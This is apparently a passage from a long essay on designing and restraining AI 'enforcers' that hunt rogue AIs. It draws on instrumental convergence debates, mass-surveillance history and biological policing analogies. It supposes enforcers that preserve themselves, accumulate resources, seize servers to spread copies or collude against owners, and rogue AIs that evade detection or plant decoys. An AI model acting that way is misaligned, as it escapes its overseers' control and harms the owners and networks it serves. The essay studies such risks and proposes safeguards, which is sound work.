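The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue anything that would raise their chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations. His examples include preserving themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. An enforcer has a reason to preserve itself because a more lenient replacement might let a rogue AI through.

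*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that the thesis conflates power being useful to an agent with the agent pursuing it. An agent may not pursue power that would help it achieve its goals, and one that does may stop well short of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He thinks language models grasp such competing values. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research.

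That answer is weak evidence about agents, because a model can say the right thing in a conversation and do something else during a long task. But Thorstad's distinction matters here, because an enforcer that cares about privacy and its mandate as well as prevention may turn down access that would help it catch more rogue AIs.

Other critics use decision theory. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random, and finds only biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving its own desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that afford more choices later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He argues that power is useful for most final goals, but that often nobody can tell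 which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Much of this dispute concerns agents whose goals are unknown. An enforcer's owners chose its goal, so they can ask whether more resources would serve it. For open-ended prevention, they almost always would. Tarsney's result also suggests that position matters, and enforcers with authority over most of the world's compute would be much closer to near-absolute power than a guard on one company's servers. These are philosophical and mathematical arguments rather than tests of real enforcers. An enforcer could also gain resources without seeking them, because its owners may accept the argument for prevention and give it more unless they have capped its compute in advance.

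### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The best-known argument that prevention may require universal surveillance is mainly about human attackers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

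Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crime or solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

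Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or many thousands, and halving the number helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. The same reasoning applies to rogue AIs. If one might be enough, catching half of them achieves little, so an enforcer has to aim to catch nearly all of them.

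Bostrom therefore considers "preventive policing", which would stop people before they could attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He also imagines states locking people up when unreliable indicators suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after a few cities had been lost.

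Under the decision rule, both figures imply that a miss is about a hundred times as bad as a wrongful detention. The rule could justify a much higher ratio. If an attack would kill a million people, the rule would permit detention at a probability of about one in a million, even if a wrongful detention counted as heavily as a death.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that such surveillance would be desirable on balance. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A world government could also fail everywhere at once if a bad ideology captured it. Waiting for a clear threat might leave only hours or days to build the system, but building it early and keeping it on standby would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before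 the system operates, and officials see only the information they need. He leaves open how likely such designs are to work.

Critics sometimes overstate Nick Bostrom's position on mass surveillance. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that he calls it necessary only in particular cases, such as when one person could use a biological weapon to start a pandemic that killed billions.

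Several replies question the premises. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development may not be inevitable.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. He also makes an argument more relevant to AI enforcers, that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. Harsh surveillance could therefore produce more of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after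 an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is persecuted in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

The decision rule leaves out the possibility that wrongful shutdowns lead owners to help rogue AIs. A novel is not evidence that this effect is large, but if one in a thousand owners of wrongly shut-down systems began to help, the 10,000 false positives in the worked example would create ten helpers, as many as there were rogue AIs at the start.

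### A draft agreement to monitor chips and research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it, using human inspectors, monitoring devices and national intelligence agencies rather than AI enforcers. The draft is still a useful guide to how much monitoring serious prevention might need.

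The main limits use FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in a training run, and the H100, an NVIDIA chip:

| Activity | Size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
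| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared facilities under continuous monitoring |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running together, the chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to their destination. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off.

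The monitoring extends to people because better algorithms could make the chip limits useless. The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of faster AI chips. Officials could interview researchers in related fields, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. How intrusive the system became would therefore depend heavily on which fields counted as related.

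Scher and colleagues reject monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would restrict research partly so that home computers never become powerful enough to need monitoring. In effect, this means watching a limited number of researchers instead of everyone.

This works only if the treaty is in place before the dangerous AI exists. Scher and colleagues say that checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, the treaty would need more invasive controls. Enforcers that hunt rogue AIs are already in that situation, because the AIs they hunt already exist.

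The draft does limit the monitors. The United States and China must both agree to any inspection of a suspected site, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can act alone to tighten the thresholds, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Attacks on another country's AI facilities must be a last resort, proportionate and publicly explained, and must stop when the threat ends.

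Most of these limits protect governments from each other and do less for a researcher under investigation by their own government, although the draft protects whistleblowers. The American and Chinese intelligence services would continue their own monitoring and receive everything the technical body collects. The treaty has no end date, but countries can withdraw with a year's notice. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the system, but they expect more authoritarianism without it, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

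### The collection of American telephone records

The United States has already seen a surveillance power grow far beyond its apparent purpose. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215, as amended in 2006, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorised investigation, for example into terrorism. That year the government persuaded a secret court that Section 215 covered the call records of millions of people under no suspicion, arguing that analysts could not know in advance which calls would matter. The court ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of who had called whom, when and for how long.

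The court let analysts search the records only for numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. But in 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met that standard. A permitted search could also extend to people three contacts away from the suspect. If everyone had 75 contacts, one search would take in more than 420,000 numbers.

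Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. The following year a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

The government's interpretation of "relevant" broadened while its stated goal, preventing terrorism, stayed the same. An enforcer's mandate could widen in the same way if it allowed access to any data relevant to finding rogue AIs. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and officials, not an AI, did the reasoning here.

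### Ways to watch less

Owners could limit monitoring to large clusters, as Scher and colleagues propose. A few large facilities hold most AI chips, so a high threshold would cover much of the world's compute without monitoring most people. Clusters of 10,000 or more chips are also fairly easy to find, while those with fewer than 100 are hard to find. But a rogue AI small enough to run below the threshold would escape notice, and better algorithms would let more AIs run on clusters that small.

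Resilience reduces the cost of a miss, which is the other side of the decision rule. If backups, prompt software repairs and manual controls for power stations cut that cost from $1 trillion to $1 billion, and a wrong shutdown still cost $1,000, the enforcer should shut down the 10,000 or so flagged systems but leave the other 9.99 million running. If the cost of a miss fell below about $1 million, a flag alone would no longer justify a shutdown. Resilience also helps against rogue AIs that no enforcer detects.

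Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience is enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against, and attackers may gain new abilities before defenders are ready. These are good reasons not to rely on resilience alone, but it would still help, because protection against ordinary attacks would let enforcers act less often on slight suspicion.

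Under a warrant requirement, an enforcer would have to convince an independent person before it searched a private system or shut one down permanently. In the worked example, a judge who spent an hour on each of the 10,000 flags would need about five years. After a second independent check, only about 20 cases would remain, which a court could hear in a few days while the enforcer paused those systems. Warrants would then be practical for the final decision, but they would not prevent the mass scanning that produced the flags unless the scanning also needed a warrant.

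Expiry dates make people decide again whether a power is necessary. Section 215 was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress repeatedly extended it while the public did not know how the government was using it. The expiry date mattered more once the public knew. The power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that left call records with the telephone companies and made the government request specific ones. For an expiry date to restrain an enforcer, the people who renew its powers would need to know which systems it had searched, how many it had wrongly shut down and what it had found.

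## How policing evolved in insects, cells and social groups

Policing is much older than courts. In biology, it means behaviour by which members of a group suppress the selfish reproduction of other members. Wasps, bees, ants and monkeys all do it, and similar mechanisms operate inside single bodies. These cases bear on AI enforcers only by analogy. They are useful because natural police have had many generations in which to turn on their own groups, so biologists can study what has restrained them and where those restraints have failed.

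### Frank's model

A member of a group can gain by helping the group produce more or by taking a larger share of what it produces. Herders on a common pasture face this choice, since each extra animal brings its owner more grass but leaves the pasture poorer. Relatives face it too, because they share only some of their genes. If no herder could enlarge their own share, they could gain only by improving the pasture. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) ranks this repression of competition alongside kin selection, the spread of traits that help relatives who carry the same genes, as a major force in the evolution of cooperation.

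He first published his model of it in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995). An individual's fitness, w, is the product of three terms:

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

Here z is how hard the individual competes with the rest of its group, a is how much it invests in policing them, and z̄ and ā are the group averages. The parameters c and d set how much policing and competing, respectively, reduce the individual's vigour. The first term is the vigour it has left. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing divides a part ā of these equally, and the rest goes to whoever competes hardest. The third term is the group's output, which falls as unpoliced competition rises.

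Relatedness, r, measures how closely an individual resembles its group genetically, counting the individual as a member. It is 1 in a group of clones and 1/n in a group of n unrelated individuals. If competing costs nothing and nobody polices, competition settles at 1 − r and everyone's fitness is r. Policing can then spread from zero if:

r < 1 − c

In a group of ten unrelated members, r is 0.1. Without policing, competition settles at 0.9 and destroys nine-tenths of what the group could produce, which leaves each member with a fitness of 0.1. If one member puts 0.1 into policing and c is 0.5, it gives up 5% of its vigour. Average policing in the group rises to 0.01 and the group's output rises from 0.1 to 0.109. The policing member's fitness is then 0.95 × 0.109, or about 0.104, which is higher than it was without policing. In a group of close relatives with r at 0.8, competition is only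 0.2 without policing. The same investment would lower the member's fitness from 0.8 to about 0.775, even though its relatives tend to police as well.

The other nine members of the first group do no policing and get 0.109, so each does best by leaving policing to someone else. Policing still spreads in the model because the member that polices does better than members of groups with no police.

This result depends on the model's assumption that policing takes a fraction of an individual's fitness. Competition has already made that fitness small, so policing reduces it least where competition is worst. If policing instead reduced fitness by a fixed amount c, the condition would become c < r(1 − r), which fails both for close relatives and for strangers in large groups. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* relaxes the same assumption and concludes that selection then favours policing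 only at intermediate relatedness, and that full policing does not evolve if policing cannot repair all the damage that selfishness does.

People can install AI enforcers without waiting for evolution to favour them, so Frank's condition does not help an owner decide whether to build any. But in his model, stricter policing leads members to compete harder when they lose little by competing, because part of their effort now goes into avoiding the police. Frank compares these members to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure makes it explode at the surface. By analogy, rogue AIs that had survived years of strict enforcement might do more damage if enforcement suddenly ended than rogue AIs that had never faced any.

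The model is also relevant to power accumulation. Frank (1996) found that small differences in strength or resources can shift most of the policing to the strongest members, because a given investment takes a smaller share of what they have. Weaker members soon stop policing. An owner would produce a similar concentration, without any evolution, by always giving the next job to the best-equipped enforcer and more compute to whichever enforcer did the most jobs.

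### Bees and wasps that eat eggs

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that other workers kill these eggs far more often than they kill the queen's.

A honeybee worker gains by laying her own eggs, because she is more closely related to her own sons than to any other males in the colony. But she also gains by removing other workers' eggs, because the queen mates with about ten males and most workers are therefore only half-sisters. By Frank's measure, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to the queen's sons and about 0.3 to the sons of other workers. Removing other workers' eggs no longer benefits her if the queen has mated with only one or two males.

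Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, estimate that without policing, the share of workers that lay eggs in a large colony should settle at (1 − R)/(1 + R), where R is the relatedness among workers. Some workers would still refrain from laying, because a colony in which everyone laid and nobody worked would die. In honeybees R is about 0.3, which gives 54%. About 40% of honeybee workers lay in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, compared with between 0.01% and 0.1% in colonies with a queen.

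The difference is very large, but policing may not explain all of it. A queenless colony is dying and rearing a last batch of males, so its workers have less to lose by laying. Some workers also lay in colonies with a queen. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated that they laid about 7% of the male eggs there, but other workers removed these so quickly that very few survived.

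*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing destroyed more of those eggs. In colonies without a queen, workers laid less in species whose workers were more closely related, as kin selection predicts, but in colonies with a queen they laid more in those species. Policing therefore seems to do more than kinship to stop workers laying eggs, though the evidence is correlational and covers only ten species.

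*When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls the workers' response acquiescence. A worker whose nestmates will eat almost any egg she lays gains more by working than by laying, and selection removes the tendency to lay. Effective policing can therefore leave few eggs to eat, so the number eaten is a poor measure of how well policing works. The number of shutdowns would likewise be a poor measure of an enforcer that deterred rogue AIs.

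Biologists still argue about why worker policing evolved. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that, across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons made up 14% of males where workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, and 0.14% where the reverse was true. But workers also police in the European hornet, whose queen usually mates only once, which makes workers more closely related to each other's sons. They may police because egg-laying workers neglect their work.

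Policing has also led some insects to evade it. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees fail to remove, possibly because the eggs carry a chemical signal like the queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay their eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers, which the queen polices, sometimes kill her. These tactics resemble the display and escape types in Lo and Zhao's model of AI systems, but the insects' tactics are observed behaviour rather than part of a model.

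### Policing among macaques and inside the body

In pigtailed macaques, a few high-ranking males police fights by stepping in, usually without taking sides. In 2006 Jessica Flack and colleagues published an experiment in which they temporarily removed some of these males from a captive group. The remaining monkeys groomed and played with fewer partners, and conflict increased. Policing had evidently made it safer to mix, as well as stopping individual fights. However, the experiment covered one group, and the removed males were among its most powerful members, so removing them may have had other effects too.

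The macaques fit Frank's prediction that the strong do most of the policing. They also show that a group can come to depend on a few enforcers and suffer when it loses them. For the same reason, an owner who had relied on AI enforcers for years might find it hard to switch them off.

Inside the body, the main examples of policing are fair meiosis and the suppression of tumours. Meiosis is the process that makes eggs and sperm. An animal has two copies of most chromosomes, and each copy normally has an equal chance of entering any one egg or sperm. Some chromosomes get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, often carrying harmful genes with them. This harm also makes the animal's other genes less likely to be passed on, so selection favours genes that suppress the bias. When each copy has an equal chance, a gene can spread only by helping the whole animal leave more offspring.

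Cells can also cheat by dividing when they should not. A fast-dividing line of cells spreads within the body even though it normally dies with its host. Bodies limit cell division, and damaged cells often destroy themselves, a process called apoptosis. Frank discusses the biologist Leonard Nunney's suggestion that larger, longer-lived animals have evolved stricter controls. This would explain why humans and mice have roughly the same incidence of cancer, although a human body goes through far more cell divisions.

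Cancer shows that a shared fate is not always enough to prevent conflict within a group. Every cell in a body loses when the body dies, but cells can go through thousands of rounds of selection before then. The same problem would arise if a fleet of AI enforcers went through fifty versions while its owner stayed in business. Traits that helped one enforcer against another could spread long before they harmed the owner.

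### Police that break the rules they enforce

The tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris* may have corrupt police. For *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) filmed eight colonies for 16 hours each. Workers laid 237 eggs, and the queen and other workers removed 91% of them within that time. They removed only 4% of the queen's 222 eggs. The queen and the workers each did about half of the policing.

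The wasps removed 58% of worker-laid eggs in the first two hours, but only 4% of the surviving eggs between the fourth and sixth hours. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that the survivors may have smelled more like the queen's eggs. If so, policing left the eggs that were hardest to detect.

Workers also attacked nestmates while they were laying eggs, and in five cases the attacker had just laid an egg herself. Empty cells are scarce, so a wasp that stops a rival or eats her egg makes room for her own. Wenseleers and colleagues proposed calling this "corrupt worker policing", comparing the wasps to police officers who abuse their authority for personal gain. The evidence is thin because the researchers saw attacks during 54 laying attempts but, for most of the attackers, did not know whether they also laid eggs.

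Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán asked in "Power and Corruption" (2011) whether hypocrisy of this kind could be stable and still keep others cooperating. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, restate their "corruption game". Individuals meet in pairs, and successful strategies become more common. There are four strategies:

- Cooperators cooperate and never punish.
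- Defectors exploit others and never punish.
- Honest enforcers cooperate and punish anyone who defects.
- Corrupt enforcers defect and punish anyone else who defects.

An ordinary defector who meets an enforcer pays a fine, p. A corrupt enforcer who meets another enforcer pays q, and punishing someone costs c. A population with corrupt enforcers is stable if:

p > q + c

Among corrupt enforcers, an ordinary defector loses p at each meeting, while a corrupt enforcer loses only q + c. Corruption therefore needs a double standard, in which enforcers are punished less than everyone else.

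Whether any cooperation survives depends on s, the amount a cooperator loses to a defector. If q + c is greater than s, cooperators persist alongside the corrupt enforcers. If it is smaller, everyone ends up corrupt. In Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's simulations, two cooperators get 2 each, a defector gets 4 from a cooperator who loses 1, two defectors get nothing, and punishing costs 0.2. With those payoffs and a fine of 5 for ordinary defectors, the original game gives:

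| Fine for a corrupt enforcer | Stable population with corruption | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All corrupt enforcers | −0.70 |
| 2 | 62.5% corrupt enforcers, 37.5% cooperators | 0.13 |
| 4 | 38.5% corrupt enforcers, 61.5% cooperators | 0.85 |
| 5 | None | – |

Universal defection, which is also always stable, would give everyone 0, and universal cooperation would give everyone 2. Hypocritical enforcers can be better than no enforcers, but only if they are fined heavily enough for their own defection. In this example, the average payoff rises above 0 once the fine for a corrupt enforcer exceeds 1.8, a little over a third of the fine for an ordinary defector. If the fine is trivial, everyone is worse off than under universal defection. Wilkins (2011) drew a similar lesson from the original paper, that societies can function with some hypocrisy in their leaders but not with too much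 hypocrisy and inequality.

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that enforcers should always face a lower punishment than others. In a reply a year later, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin undermined that advice by adding a tiny reward from cooperators to everyone who punishes, such as a little extra status or a salary out of taxes. A population of honest enforcers then becomes stable if the fines for enforcers and for others both exceed the extra profit from cheating a cooperator, which is 2 in the example. In simulations that started with almost everyone corrupt, up to 80% of runs ended with honest enforcers, most often when the two fines were about equal.

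The outcome also depended on the starting population. Every run that began near universal cooperation ended in corruption or general defection rather than with honest enforcers. With the fines of 5 and 4 in the third row of the table, both a corrupt population and an honest one would be stable once the payment exists, so good rules alone would not remove corruption that has already taken hold.

Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson reached the idea of the selfish punisher by a different argument, in which a cheat gains by punishing other cheats because that leaves more cooperators for it to exploit. *Selfish Punishment* (Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson, 2007) reports a simulation in which altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, so that the punishers tended to be the selfish members. According to Binghamton University, Eldakar and Wilson interpret this more charitably as a division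 of labour, in which altruists let the punishers exploit them and the punishers keep other cheats away in return.

The models differ on how common selfish punishers should be. In *The evolution of competition and policing*, a genetic version of Frank's model, the most competitive types are equally likely to be police or civilians. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* places individuals on a grid where they interact only with neighbours. In the run it illustrates, punishers who defect almost vanish and punishers who cooperate take over. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues, 2018) found that the outcome depends on how power is distributed. A strong, selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic when power was very unequal, but when power was more equal, the members punished collectively and the society was more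 egalitarian, as in human groups where coalitions hold down would-be rulers.

Experiments with people give less support to the idea that hypocritical enforcers are useful. In one described in Nautilus, group members contributed to a common fund and could bribe a leader who had the power to punish them. Allowing bribes cut contributions by 25%, and leaders with stronger powers of punishment were about twice as likely to accept them. Corruption may also come in cycles. In a model of bribery summarised by IIASA (2019), a research institute in Austria, corruption rises as cooperation falls, then declines again. An owner who audited AI enforcers while corruption was low could wrongly conclude that they would stay honest.

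A selfish AI enforcer could be hard to detect because it would punish eagerly. A wasp that wants an empty cell has a strong reason to attack rivals, and an enforcer that had begun to pursue its own spread would have a similar reason to clear other AIs off servers it could then occupy. Its enforcement score could be excellent, so its owner would have to check what happened to the servers afterwards.

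### What restrains natural police

A honeybee worker's genes reach the next generation almost entirely through the colony's queens and males, so policing that harms the colony also harms the spread of her own genes. By default, an AI enforcer's spread doesn't depend on the health of the network it protects. If it wrongly shuts down a hospital's programs, the number of copies of the enforcer stays the same unless someone reduces it. Owners would have to create that dependence, for example by allotting copies according to how well the whole network is running and ignoring individual captures. They could also make the same number of copies of every enforcer that meets a fixed standard, much as fair meiosis gives each of a parent's two copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on.

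Kinship among the enforcers is no substitute for kinship with the people they protect. Copies of one AI model are as alike as clones, and in Frank's model clones do not compete with each other. But their group would include only enforcers, so if their similarity led them to cooperate at all, they might cooperate against their owner. Kinship restrains selfishness in nature because selection has acted on it for many generations, and nobody has shown an equivalent in a fleet of AI systems.

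Honeybees have no separate police force. Any worker that eats other workers' eggs risks having her own eaten by any of thousands of equals, so no enforcer is exempt from policing. AI enforcers could inspect each other this way, but only if their owners gave them the access and instructions to do so. The corruption game suggests that the penalty for a corrupt enforcer would have to be close to the penalty for a rogue AI. Frank's results on strength suggest that the enforcers would also need roughly equal resources, or a few of them would take over the inspections.

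The rewards of corruption are also small in insects. A tree wasp worker that eats a rival's egg gains one empty cell, and she can't use it to gain many more. Wenseleers and colleagues estimate that a laying worker produces eggs about 4.5 times more slowly than the queen. An AI enforcer's gains might compound, because a captured server can run another copy of the enforcer, which can capture more servers. AI enforcers therefore lack this limit unless people impose it. The simplest way would be a rule that every seized machine goes back to its owner and that no enforcer ever runs on hardware it has helped to seize.

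Sterility is the restraint AI enforcers come closest to having already, since an ordinary AI model cannot make another without tools and permission. This limits what a single corrupt enforcer can gain, but enforcers can still change over successive versions. Worker bees evolved policing while leaving almost no offspring, because colonies whose workers policed well produced more queens and males, which passed the trait on. A company that retrains its best enforcers can similarly pass their traits on to later versions.

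Police can also lose their sterility when they enter another group. Parasitic workers of the Cape honeybee enter the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs there, which the host's police do not recognise and so do not remove. Similarly, an AI enforcer whose owner reliably detected and deleted unauthorised copies could begin to multiply on a customer's network if the systems there treated every copy as a legitimate guard.

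## How the immune system restrains its own killer cells

The immune system is a closer natural model of a fleet of AI enforcers than a beehive is, because its cells can kill, differ from one another, reproduce and undergo selection, all inside the body they protect. Worker bees police their colony too, but they leave almost no offspring. An adult human has several hundred billion T cells, white blood cells that kill infected or cancerous cells or direct other cells against an infection, and a T cell that finds a target can divide many times. The comparison is still an analogy, and most of the proposals for enforcers below are untested.

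Each T cell has its own receptor, a surface protein that binds to molecules of a particular shape. Young T cells build the genes for it by joining DNA segments at random and adding or removing letters at the joints. This could in theory produce more than 10¹⁵ different receptors, according to *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, estimate that one person has at least 100 million different receptors among the T cells that have not yet met a target. When a receptor binds to a piece of a virus, the cell divides and its descendants inherit the receptor, so Lewontin's three conditions for selection all hold.

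Random assembly inevitably produces some receptors that fit the body's own molecules, and selection alone would make the T cells that carry them more common. A match can make a T cell multiply whether or not its target is harmful, much as a shutdown count rewards an enforcer for shutting down harmless programs. A T cell that attacks a virus runs out of targets once the body clears the infection, but one that attacks the thyroid has targets for as long as the thyroid lasts. T cells do attack the body in autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes, in which they destroy the cells that make insulin. Most people never develop such a disease, because several restraints act on T cells at different points in their lives.

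### Testing against the body's own molecules

New T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where other cells display fragments of the body's proteins on holders called MHC molecules. T cells normally recognize their targets only on MHC molecules, so a young T cell that cannot bind to any of the displays is useless and dies. One that binds too strongly is dangerous. It may destroy itself, become a regulatory cell that restrains other T cells, or survive in an unresponsive state, according to *Deconstructing the Thymic Microenvironment Through Genesis to Senescence*.

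Many proteins normally occur in only one organ, so the thymus would not contain them by default. A gene called AIRE switches on the genes for many of these proteins in some thymus cells. People with a faulty AIRE gene can develop a rare disease in which the immune system attacks several hormone-producing glands.

Yates (2014), in *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, reports wide agreement that at most 5% of the T cells that reach the testing stage go on to mature. *Modeling the Dynamics of T-Cell Development in the Thymus* puts the death rate at between 90% and 97.5%. It also describes an experiment on individual receptors in which 85% failed because they bound too weakly and half of the rest failed because they bound too strongly, so most of the rejected cells were useless rather than dangerous.

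Many dangerous cells still survive this testing. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes*, measured this with a protein fragment that only men's bodies make. On average, about 1 in 68,000 killer T cells recognised the fragment in seven women, compared with 1 in 200,000 in nine men. Testing had apparently removed only two-thirds of these cells, leaving an average man with about a million that could recognise his own tissue. When grown in the laboratory with strong stimulation, the men's cells killed male target cells about as well as the women's did. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* cites one group's estimate that up to 4% of circulating killer T cells recognise the body's own molecules.

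Self-reactive T cells escape the thymus partly because no T cell meets all of the body's proteins there. According to *Where AIRE we now?*, each display cell makes only some of the organ-specific proteins, and the selection varies from cell to cell. Each T cell visits a limited number of display cells. Sodi and colleagues report an estimate that each receptor may meet only 1% to 5% of the body's protein fragments. They find little evidence that the thymus removes every T cell against any particular fragment. Legoux, Lim and colleagues found in *CD4+ T Cell Tolerance to Tissue-Restricted Self Antigens* that the mouse thymus deleted no helper T cells against some organ-specific molecules.

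Deleting T cells as they develop still matters. *Perp Deficiency Induces Defective Negative Selection and Autoimmune Arthritis in Aged Mice* reports that when researchers disabled a mouse gene that helps developing T cells die, more of the cells survived and the mice developed arthritis in old age.

Yu and colleagues suggest that stricter testing would do more harm than good, because removing every T cell that could recognise the body would leave gaps in the defence against infection. Many fragments of viruses and bacteria differ from the nearest human fragment by a single amino acid, one link in the protein chain. Yu and colleagues took a fragment of the hepatitis C virus and made versions with each of the 20 amino acids at one position. They found human T cells that recognised each version, including one that earlier researchers had reported as a blind spot.

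A developer could copy the thymus by running each new enforcer against a library of legitimate systems before release, then rejecting or retraining any that attacked one. The library would need its own version of AIRE, because the most important systems, such as power-station controls, run in places the developer cannot see, so their operators would have to supply copies or simulations. Testing on a small sample would not be enough. An enforcer that would wrongly attack three programs in the library would have about an 86% chance of passing a test on a random 5% of it. Unlike a T cell, an enforcer can be tested against the whole library, but the test would still not cover programs that nobody has contributed.

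The gaps that worry Yu and colleagues would also appear in a fleet of enforcers. If the developer rejected every enforcer that was ever suspicious of a hospital's scheduling program, the remaining enforcers might ignore a rogue AI disguised as such a program.

Sodi and colleagues discuss how a leaky test can still protect well if T cells attack only when enough of them respond together. Suppose 12 T cells in a tissue can recognise a virus. Another 12 could have recognised a healthy cell, but the thymus deleted eight of them, leaving four. If an attack needs ten T cells, the body attacks the virus and leaves the healthy cell alone, even though a third of the dangerous T cells escaped deletion. Enforcers could similarly vote before a shutdown, but voting would add little if they were all copies of one model, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

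### Requiring a second signal

A T cell that has left the thymus normally needs a second signal, in addition to a receptor match, before it can start an attack. The signal comes from the cell that displays the fragment, and the T cell receives it through a protein called CD28. Display cells generally send this signal more strongly after they detect signs of infection, so it provides information that the T cell's receptor cannot.

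The obvious equivalent for AI enforcers is a second authorisation, such as a warrant, before any shutdown. The biology suggests that this authorisation should rest on evidence other than the enforcer's own. If an enforcer suspects a program because of its code, for example, the second party could check whether anyone has reported damage or whether the registered owner can account for the program. A second party who saw only the enforcer's summary would add much less.

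In 1987 the immunologists Jenkins and Schwartz showed that a T cell becomes unresponsive if its receptor finds a match without a second, confirming signal. An owner could similarly suspend any enforcer that repeatedly flagged targets without confirmation, which would select against those too quick to raise alarms. Rogue AIs might exploit this rule by planting harmless programs that looked suspicious, causing the best enforcers to raise false alarms and lose their powers.

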